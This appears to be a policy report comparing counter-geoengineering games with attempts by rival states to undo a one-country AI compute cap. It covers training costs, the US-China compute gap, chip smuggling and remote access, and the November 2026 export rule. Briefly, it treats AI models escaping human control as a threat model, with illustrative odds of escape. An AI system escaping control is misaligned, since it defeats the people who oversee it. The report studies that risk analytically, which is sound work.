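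The results so far assume that warming costs the same as cooling. When Heyen and colleagues dropped this assumption, they found that a large cost difference in either direction makes the clash more likely. If warming is almost free, B gets nearly what it wants in a clash and has little reason to sign a treaty. If warming is extremely expensive, B can do so little of it that A has little reason to compromise. The deployment treaty does best when warming costs around five times as much as cooling.

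In the worked case, if warming is seven times as expensive as cooling, A's payoff in the clash improves from −25.2 to −9.8. A would then reject the moratorium, but both A and B would still prefer the deployment treaty to the clash. That leaves the deployment treaty as the only one both would sign, and the joint payoff is −13.4 instead of −20.5. The same happens for any cost ratio between about 1.5 and 20. Leaking methane would cost Russia between seven and 18 times as much as the cooling it cancelled, so this expensive threat might lead to a better result than a cheap one. The comparison is only suggestive, because the cost of lost gas rises roughly in proportion to the amount, not with its square as in the worked case.

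Heyen and colleagues also modelled seven countries, one of which wants much more cooling than the other six. The pattern is similar, except that the would-be free driver can also form smaller treaties with some of the others. The threat of counter-geoengineering makes these treaties stable over a wider range of conditions.

### What if the countries play repeatedly?

*Contesting the climate* (Bas and Mahajan, 2020) also finds that countries with different preferences can waste a great deal by cooling and warming at the same time. Its theory includes military force as another way to stop a country from changing the temperature. In a one-off game, countries can't punish cheating later, so the paper then repeats the game indefinitely. The two countries make an agreement, and if either breaks it, both go back to working against each other permanently.

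Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, simplified this game to see how much countries must care about the future for an agreement to last. In this version, each country's loss is the square of the gap between the actual temperature and the one it prefers, plus z times the sum of the squares of both countries' interventions. A higher z means that people believe geoengineering is more dangerous.

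Lehmann found that fear of geoengineering makes an agreement harder to sustain. Suppose one of two countries wants the world a degree cooler, the other wants it a degree warmer, and they agree to do nothing. Each then loses 1 per period.

With z = 1, a country that cheats cuts its loss from 1 to 0.5 for one period, then loses 3 in every later period of the clash, 2 more than under the agreement. With z = 10, the cheat gains only 0.09, but the clash that follows is also much milder because both countries are afraid to intervene much. Each then loses 1.2 per period, only 0.2 more than under the agreement. Raising z from 1 to 10 therefore reduces the punishment for cheating by more than it reduces the gain.

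Lehmann expresses this as the lowest discount factor at which the agreement survives. A discount factor of 0.2 means a country values a loss in the next period at 20% of the same loss now. The minimum is 0.2 for z = 1, 0.286 for z = 4 and 0.3125 for z = 10. The more dangerous a country thinks geoengineering is, the more it must care about the future for the agreement to survive.

But this effect is limited. Lehmann's formulas reduce to a minimum of z/(3z + 2) for the most stable agreement, which never exceeds one third however large z is. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year values a loss 20 years away at more than a third of the same loss today. If the other country noticed cheating within a few years, even a rather short-sighted government would keep to the agreement. Lehmann's result matters more if a country could cheat undetected for a long time, but the model assumes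 it can't.

### Getting out of a clash

Agreements are harder to reach once the methane is in the air. De Bolle and Kolemen describe a trap in which aerosols and methane offset each other and both sides are worse off than before, but warming would speed up if they stopped together, because the methane outlasts the aerosols. They conclude that the countries doing the cooling could not negotiate their way out.

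That seems too pessimistic. The two sides could agree to stop releasing methane first and reduce the aerosols gradually as the methane disappeared. After five years of the mild scheme, this would take about 0.14 million tonnes of sulphur in the first year and half as much eight years later, well below the amount the programme was already injecting.

B would have to tolerate some of A's aerosols for a decade or two and trust A not to use the arrangement as cover for more cooling. That might be difficult after the two countries had just spent five years undoing each other's work. A long contest would also leave more methane in the atmosphere. A therefore has a reason to settle before the leak begins, while B, which wants a warmer world, may not mind waiting.

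### Would governments really play this game?

Some researchers doubt that a single country would start solar geoengineering alone. Parker and colleagues cite arguments that only major powers could sustain a programme, and that even they depend too much on other countries to go ahead against strong opposition. Weitzman thinks that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it if nobody opposed it. Finus and Furini call Heyen and colleagues' scenarios "a mix of science fiction and war games", and prefer to study how geoengineering affects efforts to cut emissions.

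In Finus and Furini's model, a country that leaves a climate treaty can prompt others to start geoengineering. The side effects of geoengineering must be bad enough to deter countries from leaving, but not so bad that nobody would believe the threat. Counter-geoengineering has a similar problem, because a gas that would deter country A may also harm country B, which would release it.

If only major powers can act, there will be fewer potential free drivers, but any contest will be between states that are hard to coerce. Möller and Young (2026) point out in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* that the United States could already launch aircraft from bases around the world without help, and that China's investments in foreign transport infrastructure may soon put it in a similar position. The Center for Climate & Security (2025) also expects strategic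 competition and weakened international institutions to shape any deployment.

Möller and Young's main complaint is that climate modellers often assume countries will cooperate for a century or more to keep temperatures down. They think rivalry is the better starting point, and that a state might use geoengineering, or threaten to use or withhold it, to coerce others. They cite one security think tank's suggestion that Russia might release aerosols itself to cause disruption, even though it wants warming.

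The countries in Heyen and colleagues' model do not cooperate automatically, so part of this criticism does not apply to it. But they still care only about the temperature and their own costs, and a government that also wants its rival to suffer may choose differently. In the worked case, moving from the deployment treaty to the clash lowers B's payoff by 7.6 and A's by 17.4. If B valued each unit of harm to A at 0.45 units of its own payoff, it would prefer the clash. This motive would have to be stronger to undo the moratorium, because moving from the moratorium to the clash lowers B's payoff by 13 and A's by only 5. B would choose the clash only if it valued each unit of harm to A at more than two and a half units of its own payoff.

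## Does a rival's computing investment cancel a cap the way warming gas cancels cooling?

In the climate games above, the countries all act on the same global temperature, so B's warming subtracts directly from A's cooling. It is much less clear what a rival's data centre would subtract from. The reasoning below is this report's own and its quantities are only illustrative, except where a source is named.

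Suppose A, the leading state in AI, plans to train its next model with 10 units of compute, and its rival B plans to use 2. A is considering capping its own training at 1 unit. The example concerns future models because a cap would not affect models that already exist.

### How the actions combine

The climate responds to the sum of all radiative forcings, but the dangers from frontier AI systems may not add up in the same way. If a single uncontrollable system could cause a catastrophe, the danger may depend mostly on the size of the largest system anywhere, and a second, smaller system may add little.

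The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined this kind of difference for public goods, which are benefits that everyone shares whether or not they contributed. Economists had usually assumed that contributions simply add up, but Hirshleifer described two other rules:

- With a sum good, all contributions count. If ten households give £50 each towards a playground, they can spend £500.
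- With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone will want the best one.
- With a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution counts. If each farmer on a coast maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch.

The danger from AI is a harm, but the same arithmetic applies. In the table, A adopts the cap, B later catches up with A's original plan, and A then drops the cap.

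| Stage | A trains at | B trains at | Largest | Total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| A caps itself | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B catches up | 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 | −9 |
| A resumes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

If danger depends on the size of the largest system, the cap lowers that size from 10 to 2, and B would have to train a system five times as large as planned to cancel the reduction. If danger depends on total training compute, the cap lowers the total from 12 to 3, and B would have to reach 11, five and a half times its original plan. The two multiples are similar because A was going to do most of the training.

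Under either rule, B's training adds to the danger, just as A's would. It replaces the danger that A gave up, whereas methane offsets cooling that A is actively producing. A closer climate parallel is carbon leakage, in which one country burns less oil, the price falls and other countries burn more.

The cap also makes B's decisions matter more. Without it, B could quadruple its plan from 2 to 8 without raising the maximum, because A's model would still be larger. With the cap, each unit B adds raises the maximum by one unit.

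The fivefold figure assumes that danger rises steadily with compute, but it may not. If systems become uncontrollable at 4 units, B only has to double its plan to bring back the whole danger. If they become uncontrollable at 20 units, neither plan would have reached that level, and the cap helps only by delaying the larger models that A would have trained later.

### Largest or total?

For loss of control, the choice between the two rules depends on whether failures are related. Suppose A's planned system has a 10% chance of escaping human control and B's has a 2% chance. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one system escapes is

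1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%,

which is almost the sum. But developers use similar methods, and methods that stop working at a certain size probably stop working for everyone. If there is one unknown size above which nobody can control a system, B's smaller system fails only when A's fails too. The probability is then 10%, the larger of the two.

When one developer dominates, it makes little difference whether the risks from different systems are independent or shared. The difference becomes important once the leader has stepped back and several rivals of similar size remain. Ten systems that each carry a 2% risk have a combined risk of 18% if the risks are independent and 2% if they all depend on the same unknown limit.

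The truth is probably in between. Hirshleifer (1985), a correction to the earlier paper, covers cases between a sum and a weakest link with a formula that ranks the contributions by size and gives each a weight. The same method works for danger. If the largest system counts in full and the others count half, A's cap lowers the danger from 11 to 2.5, and B must grow to 10.5 to bring the danger back to 11.

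### Restraint as a weakest-link good

If danger depends on the largest system, safety depends on whichever state holds back least, which makes restraint a weakest-link good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies all three of Hirshleifer's categories to AI. In its similar weakest-link case, unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone, just as a disease that one country fails to notice can spread to the rest.

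Whether A caps itself at 1 or at 2, the largest system in the world is B's, at 2. A therefore loses something by cutting from 2 to 1 and makes nobody safer. In Hirshleifer's two-person case, each person matches but never exceeds what the other gives, up to the most he or she is willing to give. The less willing of the two therefore sets the level for both.

Hirshleifer's general finding is more encouraging. People come closer to providing enough of a weakest-link good than of a sum good, and fall further short with a best-shot good. In the weakest-link case, a farmer who neglects the sea wall floods his own fields too, and cannot rely on his neighbours to make up for it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory results that strongly confirm the finding.

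That result probably applies only partly to compute. The farmer who shirks only saves some labour, whereas a state that shirks gets a powerful AI model and possibly an advantage over every state that held back. Restraint works like the sea wall only if states fear the harm it would prevent more than they want the model.

### A narrower lead can do harm by itself

The cap may lose some of its benefit even if B buys no extra chips. A planned to lead by 8 units, but it would trail by 1 under a cap of 1 and lead by only 1 under a cap of 3. Developers who are nearly level have more reason to hurry, and they can save time by testing less.

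*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple formula for this. When every team knows how far along the others are, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. The lead is measured on a scale where abandoning all precautions gains a team one point. If losing is as bad as a disaster, enmity is 1, so a lead of 0.8 gives an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and a lead of 0.2 gives 20%.

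Other work reaches similar conclusions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that unsafe development is faster and easier than safe development, so those who ignore safety may get there first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also expect states to be most tempted to cut corners when the race is close.

The strategic model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a more mixed result. When the rivals are very hostile and similar in ability, the laggard already uses unsafe technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When the laggard is weak or the hostility is moderate, it doesn't use the unsafe technology until it has caught up. B starts far behind in the 10-and-2 example, so in this model too, a cap that lets B catch up is more likely to add to the danger.

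The largest system has shrunk from 10 units to 2, so haste would have to make each unit five times as dangerous to cancel the cap. That is a large increase, though perhaps not impossible if a developer skips a test that would have revealed a serious fault. A might also become more careless. It can't train a larger model, but it can release its models sooner or let them act with less supervision.

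Aerosols have no comparable weakness, because a tonne of sulphur in the stratosphere reflects the same amount of sunlight whether or not another country is close behind.

### The rival wants the product

Russia would get nothing from venting methane except the warming, and it would have no reason to continue once the aerosols were gone. A state that trains a large AI model can sell it or use it in its own factories and armed forces, so undoing a cap may even make the state money.

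Companies already have this motive without a cap. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Governments have a further reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states compete to protect themselves because they cannot count on help, even if they have no desire to dominate. The AI rival is therefore much more like the opening section's neighbour who practises the drums at midnight than like one of Stedman's wreckers of peace agreements.

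This changes what A can bargain with. A country that cancels cooling because it objects to it will stop if the cooling stops. B doesn't object to A's cap, and presumably benefits from a weaker competitor, so it would keep training even if A dropped the cap. A therefore can't persuade B to hold back by offering to drop the cap, and would have to offer something B values as much as the models B would give up.

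B could still develop hostile motives. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese experts see both American calls to slow down and opposing calls to press on as ways of containing China. If A combines its cap with export controls and describes the package as a way to stay ahead, B may want to defeat it on principle. But B would have many reasons to train large models even without this grievance.

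### The roles are reversed

A compute cap is a decision not to act, unlike putting aerosols into the stratosphere. The cap therefore resembles a geoengineering moratorium that only one country has signed, and the rival resembles the free driver.

| | Mild solar geoengineering | One-country compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Who pushes the shared outcome | A, by cooling | B, by training |
| Who objects | B | A |
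| Available counter-action | B releases a warming gas | A resumes training |
| Result | The temperature returns towards its old path | The danger remains or grows, and A regains its position |

Roussel and colleagues describe a similar situation, which they call "Subversion". The leading state fears a catastrophe enough to pause, while the laggard fears it less, sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. The laggard isn't strictly a free driver, because training a frontier model costs far more than flying a few aircraft loads of sulphur, but income from the model can repay that cost.

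A has no good way to counter B's investment. If A resumes after B has reached 10, the largest system stays at 10 and the total rises from 11 to 20. A recovers its relative position but doesn't reduce the danger. A also can't respond by holding back further, the way a country that is cooling the planet can respond to methane with more aerosols. A has only one unit left to give up, and giving it up wouldn't reduce the danger if the danger depends on the largest system.

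A could reduce the danger directly only by stopping B's training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would use sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt others' development of superintelligence. Sabotaging a data centre is equivalent to shooting down the aircraft that spray the aerosols. Parker and colleagues studied counter-geoengineering partly because it might give a state an alternative to that kind of attack, but there seems to be no similar alternative for compute.

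A could still threaten to resume training in the hope that B would hold back. This would be the counterpart of the climate veto, but it would remove less of B's gain. The veto works because cancelled cooling is worthless, whereas B's model would still write software and run factories in B, even if it no longer gave B an advantage over A once A had one too. The threat deters B only if B would rather neither state had a model than both did.

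### Is the threat to resume training credible?

Parker and colleagues' three conditions for a credible counter-action were low cost compared with the expected harm, tolerable side effects and a short enough life. Resuming training meets the cost condition fairly easily, because a cap on training does not take away A's chips and A would get a useful model for its money. Meeting it would be harder if companies had stopped building data centres during the cap, or if their best researchers had gone abroad.

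Side effects are a more serious problem. If A adopted the cap because it believed training at 10 might cause a catastrophe, its threat to train at 10 also threatens itself. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that considers a catastrophe bad enough does best to pause even while its rival races. B therefore has less reason to fear that A will abandon the cap the more sincerely A believes in its reasons for it.

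The credibility of A's threat to resume also depends on timing. If A resumed while B was still at 2, the largest system would go from 2 to 10, and A itself would create the danger. Once B has reached 10, A can match it without raising the maximum, so the threat becomes much easier to believe. But by then B has already trained the model that the threat was supposed to prevent.

The condition on lifetime is the hardest to meet. Aerosols and methane disappear in time, but a trained model is a set of numbers in computer files, and the files don't decay. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that software and data are relatively easy to copy, share and steal. A developer can delete its own files, but once outsiders have copies, nobody can be sure of having found them all. In this respect a published model is more like sulphur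 hexafluoride, the gas that Parker and colleagues compared to a doomsday device.

The comparison is a little too harsh in two ways. First, a model does nothing until somebody runs it, and running many copies of a large one takes a lot of chips, so a government that controls the chips can limit its use. Second, training takes weeks or months, so A could start a large run, tell B about it and offer to stop before the end. The partly trained model would remain, but it should be less capable than a finished one.

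The same permanence applies to B's investment. If B trains a model at 10 and joins an agreement a year later, the agreement can prevent the next model, but B would still have the existing one. After a late climate settlement, the states have to wait for the methane to decay, whereas a trained model might last indefinitely.

### What a cap in one country could still achieve

Emery-Xu and colleagues divide AI risks into accidents, misuse by malicious people, and structural risks, which come from changes in the surrounding environment and incentives. Loss of control is a type of accident, and competition for military advantage is a structural risk. A's cap works differently against each kind of risk.

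**Loss of control** comes closest to the largest-system rule, at least if failures have a common cause. The cap cuts the danger from 10 to 2 immediately, but the benefit shrinks as B grows. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must extend to all countries. This is right for a permanent halt, since each time a country signs, the next-largest developer outside the agreement becomes the largest. But the leader's own restraint can bring the biggest single reduction. In the example, it removes 8 of the 10 units of danger.

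A can also get most of that reduction without falling behind. If it caps itself at 3, it keeps a lead of 1 and still lowers the maximum by 7 units, seven-eighths of the most it could achieve by capping itself. A would have to know how large B's models were, and the small lead might encourage the corner-cutting described above. Still, a cap slightly above B's level seems better for A than one below it.

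**Misuse** depends on which models malicious people can use. If A offers its model only through a closely monitored online service while B publishes the files of a smaller one, criminals may prefer B's. A's cap would then do little to prevent misuse, even if B never expanded. But if A was going to publish its model, or couldn't protect the files from thieves, the cap would keep criminals from getting a model of size 10 until someone else trained one. For large-scale fraud, the number of copies that criminals can run may matter more than the size of the best model. That number is closer to a sum, and a limit on training does not directly affect it.

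**Military advantage** depends on the difference between the two states' compute. The cap immediately turns A's lead of 8 into a deficit of 1, and all of B's later growth widens that deficit. B is adding to a disadvantage the cap creates for A rather than cancelling a benefit, since A never stood to gain militarily from the cap. That growing disadvantage may end the cap even while it is still reducing the risk of an accident.

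The loss may be smaller than it looks from these numbers, because states also need compute to run their models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could use its larger stock of chips, about nine times China's, to run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military. A training cap would leave A free to do this. But A would run many copies of a weaker model against fewer copies of a stronger one, and it is hard to say in general which side would win.

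A could also use some of the spare computing power for safety research. Blomquist and colleagues treat safety breakthroughs as best-shot goods, because once one team finds a better way to verify or control a system, everyone can use it. Other countries may leave the work to A, as Hirshleifer's theory predicts, but a discovery by A, unlike restraint, keeps its value even if B contributes nothing. It could make B's model of size 10 safer too, if B adopts the method. Some of the research might also help B build a more capable model because safety and capability are often difficult to separate, as Blomquist and colleagues warn.

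## How much would a rival have to spend, and how much time would a cap still buy?

In the 10-and-2 example, B could grow fivefold just by deciding to. A real rival has to pay for the extra compute, find someone who can supply the chips, and wait for them to arrive. Nobody seems to have worked out how much a rival would have to spend to undo a compute cap, or how long it would take, so most of the calculations here are illustrations based on published figures.

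### The price of a training run

An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second completes 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million.

Two dollars an hour is now a little low for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

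| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | At $2.00 | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.69 million | $1.4 million | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | $190 million | $250 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 690 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion |

The largest runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $950 million at October's transaction price.

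Newer chips can lower the cost. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.25 times as many operations a second as the H100, so it costs less per operation if it rents for under about $6 an hour. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles the speed of either chip, though some steps need the higher precision. A skilled developer with good chips might pay half what the table shows.

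### What the price leaves out

The final training run is only a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Josh You's data note for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023.

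Some of this pays for running models for customers. Larsen and Dean describe an example company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. The same share of $40 billion would be about $26 billion a year, more than 13 times the price of a 10²⁷ run. Most of the difference would go to experiments, many of which fail.

A rival that follows can skip some of the failures because it knows roughly what worked. If it spent 3 to 13 times the cost of the final training run, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would cost it about $6 billion to $25 billion, plus salaries. For comparison, the methane leak would cost Russia about $35 billion a year.

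A state that expects nobody to rent it chips has to buy them and put up buildings to house them. A hundred thousand H100s, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in under ten months, cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, not counting the buildings, cooling and power supply. But the state can use the chips again for its next model.

### Strict caps are cheap to exceed

A higher cap costs more to exceed. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that a developer could break with about $2 million of rented compute. Many universities and a fair number of private individuals could afford this, so the proposal also restricts who may hold large numbers of chips. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much harder to exceed, but it would permit larger models than any developer trained in 2025.

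For both compute caps and geoengineering, the version that does most to avoid harm is also the cheapest to offset. Russia, for example, has enough gas to cancel the low dose used in moderate geoengineering, but not the higher doses.

The resemblance is weaker than it looks, though, because B can exceed a cap without undoing its effect. Suppose A would have trained at 10²⁷ FLOP but caps itself at 10²⁴. B can exceed the cap for $2 million by training a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but that model brings back very little of the danger that the cap removed. To bring back all of it, B has to train at 10²⁷ FLOP and pay $1.9 billion, the same as if A had capped itself at 10²⁶. B's cost of fully undoing the cap therefore depends on what A would have trained without it, whereas Russia's cost of full cancellation depends on how much cooling the others do.

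So a stricter cap is no cheaper to undo completely, but it lets many more actors undo a little of it. That matters if models become dangerous at around 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How large is the compute gap?

For China, the rival most American proposals focus on, chips are probably a bigger obstacle than money. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates the compute gap by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms, at home or by remote access.

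It considers two American policies. Under the transactional one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American computing power, but steers them to large US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington closes off remote access and smuggling, and withdraws Nvidia's licences to sell its H200 chip to China. The outcome in 2030 also depends on how quickly China increases its own chip production.

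| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep the United States from committing to either.

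If we set the American total in 2030 at 100 in every case, Chinese firms have 20 or 33 under the transactional policy and 6 or 20 under strict enforcement, where the higher figure in each pair assumes fast growth in Chinese chip production. That growth adds about 14 points under either policy, and access to American chips adds about the same. Washington controls only the access. Strict enforcement might also encourage Chinese production, since Chinese firms that cannot get Nvidia's chips have more reason to buy Huawei's.

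Other estimates of the present gap are similar. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack's figure, noted earlier, is nine to one. Counts by location leave out the computing power Chinese firms rent abroad, so they can make the gap look larger than it is.

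The ratio of American to Chinese spending is of the same order. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that China plans to invest $532 billion over five years, or about $106 billion a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion this year, more than six times China's annual figure.

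### From a gap to a delay

Suppose that A has G times as much compute as B, and that B's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years B has gᵗ times what it started with, so it reaches A's present level when gᵗ = G. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln G ÷ ln g.

A rival that doubles every year would close a 7x gap in t = 1.95 ÷ 0.69 = 2.8 years. The table gives the wait in years for each of Rhodium Group's ratios.

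| Gap | Rival doubles each year | Rival triples | Rival grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5x | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 7x | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 12x | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 17x | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

A's lead in time grows only with the logarithm of the gap, so doubling the gap adds just the time B takes to double once. If B grows sixfold a year, widening the gap from 6x to 12x gives A less than five extra months.

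Which column applies depends on how fast the rival's effective compute grows. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a rival that kept up with the world would roughly double or triple its hardware annually. A common estimate is that better algorithms also cut the training compute a language model needs for the same result to about a third each year. A rival that doubles its hardware and triples its efficiency in a year increases its effective compute sixfold.

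The answer also depends on what A fears. If A fears that B will build a model with a given dangerous capability, the sixfold column applies, because B gets there with better algorithms as well as more chips. If A fears being overtaken, it matters that a cap on FLOP leaves A free to improve its algorithms too. When both sides improve them equally, B overtakes A only once its hardware catches up, so the doubling column applies. Starting from 7x, B could train the equivalent of A's present best model after about 13 months and still trail A for another 20.

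### Checking the formula against the present lag

The formula also predicts how far B trails when both sides grow at the same rate, so it can be tested. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* says the United States has about seven times China's computing power and its leading developers are six to nine months ahead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also says the best Chinese models trail by several months or more. For a sevenfold gap and sixfold annual growth, the formula predicts a lag of 13 months.

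The most likely reason for the difference is that countries don't train models. Companies do, and Parrack puts the ratio between a leading American developer and a Chinese one at only about 3.5. With sixfold growth this gives

ln 3.5 ÷ ln 6 = 0.70 years,

or a little over eight months, which is within the observed range. It would be unwise to make too much of this, since the growth rate is rough and Chinese developers also learn from American models. Still, a national ratio of seven clearly does not buy seven times as much of anything.

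A rival's present lag gives a good first estimate of how long a cap in one country could delay a dangerous model. Suppose A would have trained such a model in January 2028 and B trails by eight months. If A stops and B carries on as before, the model first appears in September 2028, eight months later, however long A keeps the cap in place. Whether B would carry on as before is a separate question. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is close to the eight months assumed here.

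Eight months is a short time to solve a hard technical problem, but it isn't nothing.

### Installed chips and the largest training run

China could shorten the delay by putting more of its chips into one project. *Why America Wins*, an older post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, argues that the compute in a single project is what counts. At the time, it put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's at barely 1%.

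If China really has 10% of the world's total and put all of it into one project, Google's lead would be only 1.5 to one. With compute growing sixfold a year, China would be less than three months behind. If China used half, the ratio would be three to one and the lag about seven months.

Bringing together even half of the installed chips would be difficult, because most are already in use, for example to run models for paying customers. They are in different cities and come from different manufacturers, and the links between them are too slow for ordinary training methods. Beijing would also have to take chips from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which would rather use them for their own models. A government might still do this if it feared losing a war.

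American companies face the same limits, and a cap would leave them with spare chips. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to split into parallel jobs. On that estimate, an American developer could cut its research compute by about 70% and still match its Chinese counterpart's pace. If China used half its compute for research and an American developer matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for running models.

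### China's own chips and electricity

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Hart. An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, the target equals about ten million H100s, which could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in three days.

Reaching the target with Chinese chips will be hard. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories, so the factories produce fewer good chips, and those chips use more electricity for the same work. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly. A shortage of either the processor or the memory delays the finished chip. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply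 chain. How fast Chinese factories can overcome these problems is very uncertain, and under strict enforcement their speed accounts for the difference between Rhodium Group's 17x and 5x.

The Chinese government seems determined to try. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would run mostly on domestic chips. Hart mentions a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. If each chip did half the work of an H100, as Huawei's published speeds suggest, that one site could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year.

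Electricity is a smaller obstacle. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so a 10²⁷ run takes about one terawatt-hour (TWh). ARI's *The Weakest Link* estimates that all of China's data centres used 140 TWh in 2024, compared with 184 to 231 TWh in the United States. Even with chips that needed three times as much electricity, the run would use about 2% of the Chinese total. The Carnegie Endowment lists grid capacity, permits and political opposition among the constraints on American construction, so a shortage of power may well limit the leader more than the rival.

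### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have also used many American chips that the United States did not intend them to have. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is the power draw of about a million H100s, which could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month if one developer had them all in one place.

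Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Ordinary servers explain some of this gap, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the total for 2026 at $11 billion or more. Stewart gives $3 billion for chips smuggled through Malaysia. The two figures cover different routes, and neither can be exact because smugglers don't report their shipments accurately.

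Renting was easier and mostly legal. A Chinese company could train its model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency had begun to map these arrangements. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian trade report that relays the South China Morning Post, gives a forecast from before the latest controls that China's remote access would rise from the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

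### The export rule of November 2026

That forecast is probably out of date. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November. The bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800,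 so the limit is around 760 H100s.

With 760 H100s, a Chinese developer could train a model of 10²⁴ FLOP in five or six weeks. It would need a year for 10²⁵ and more than ten years for 10²⁶. The rule adds together data centres that work as one, so a developer can't get around it by renting 700 chips in each of 20 linked buildings.

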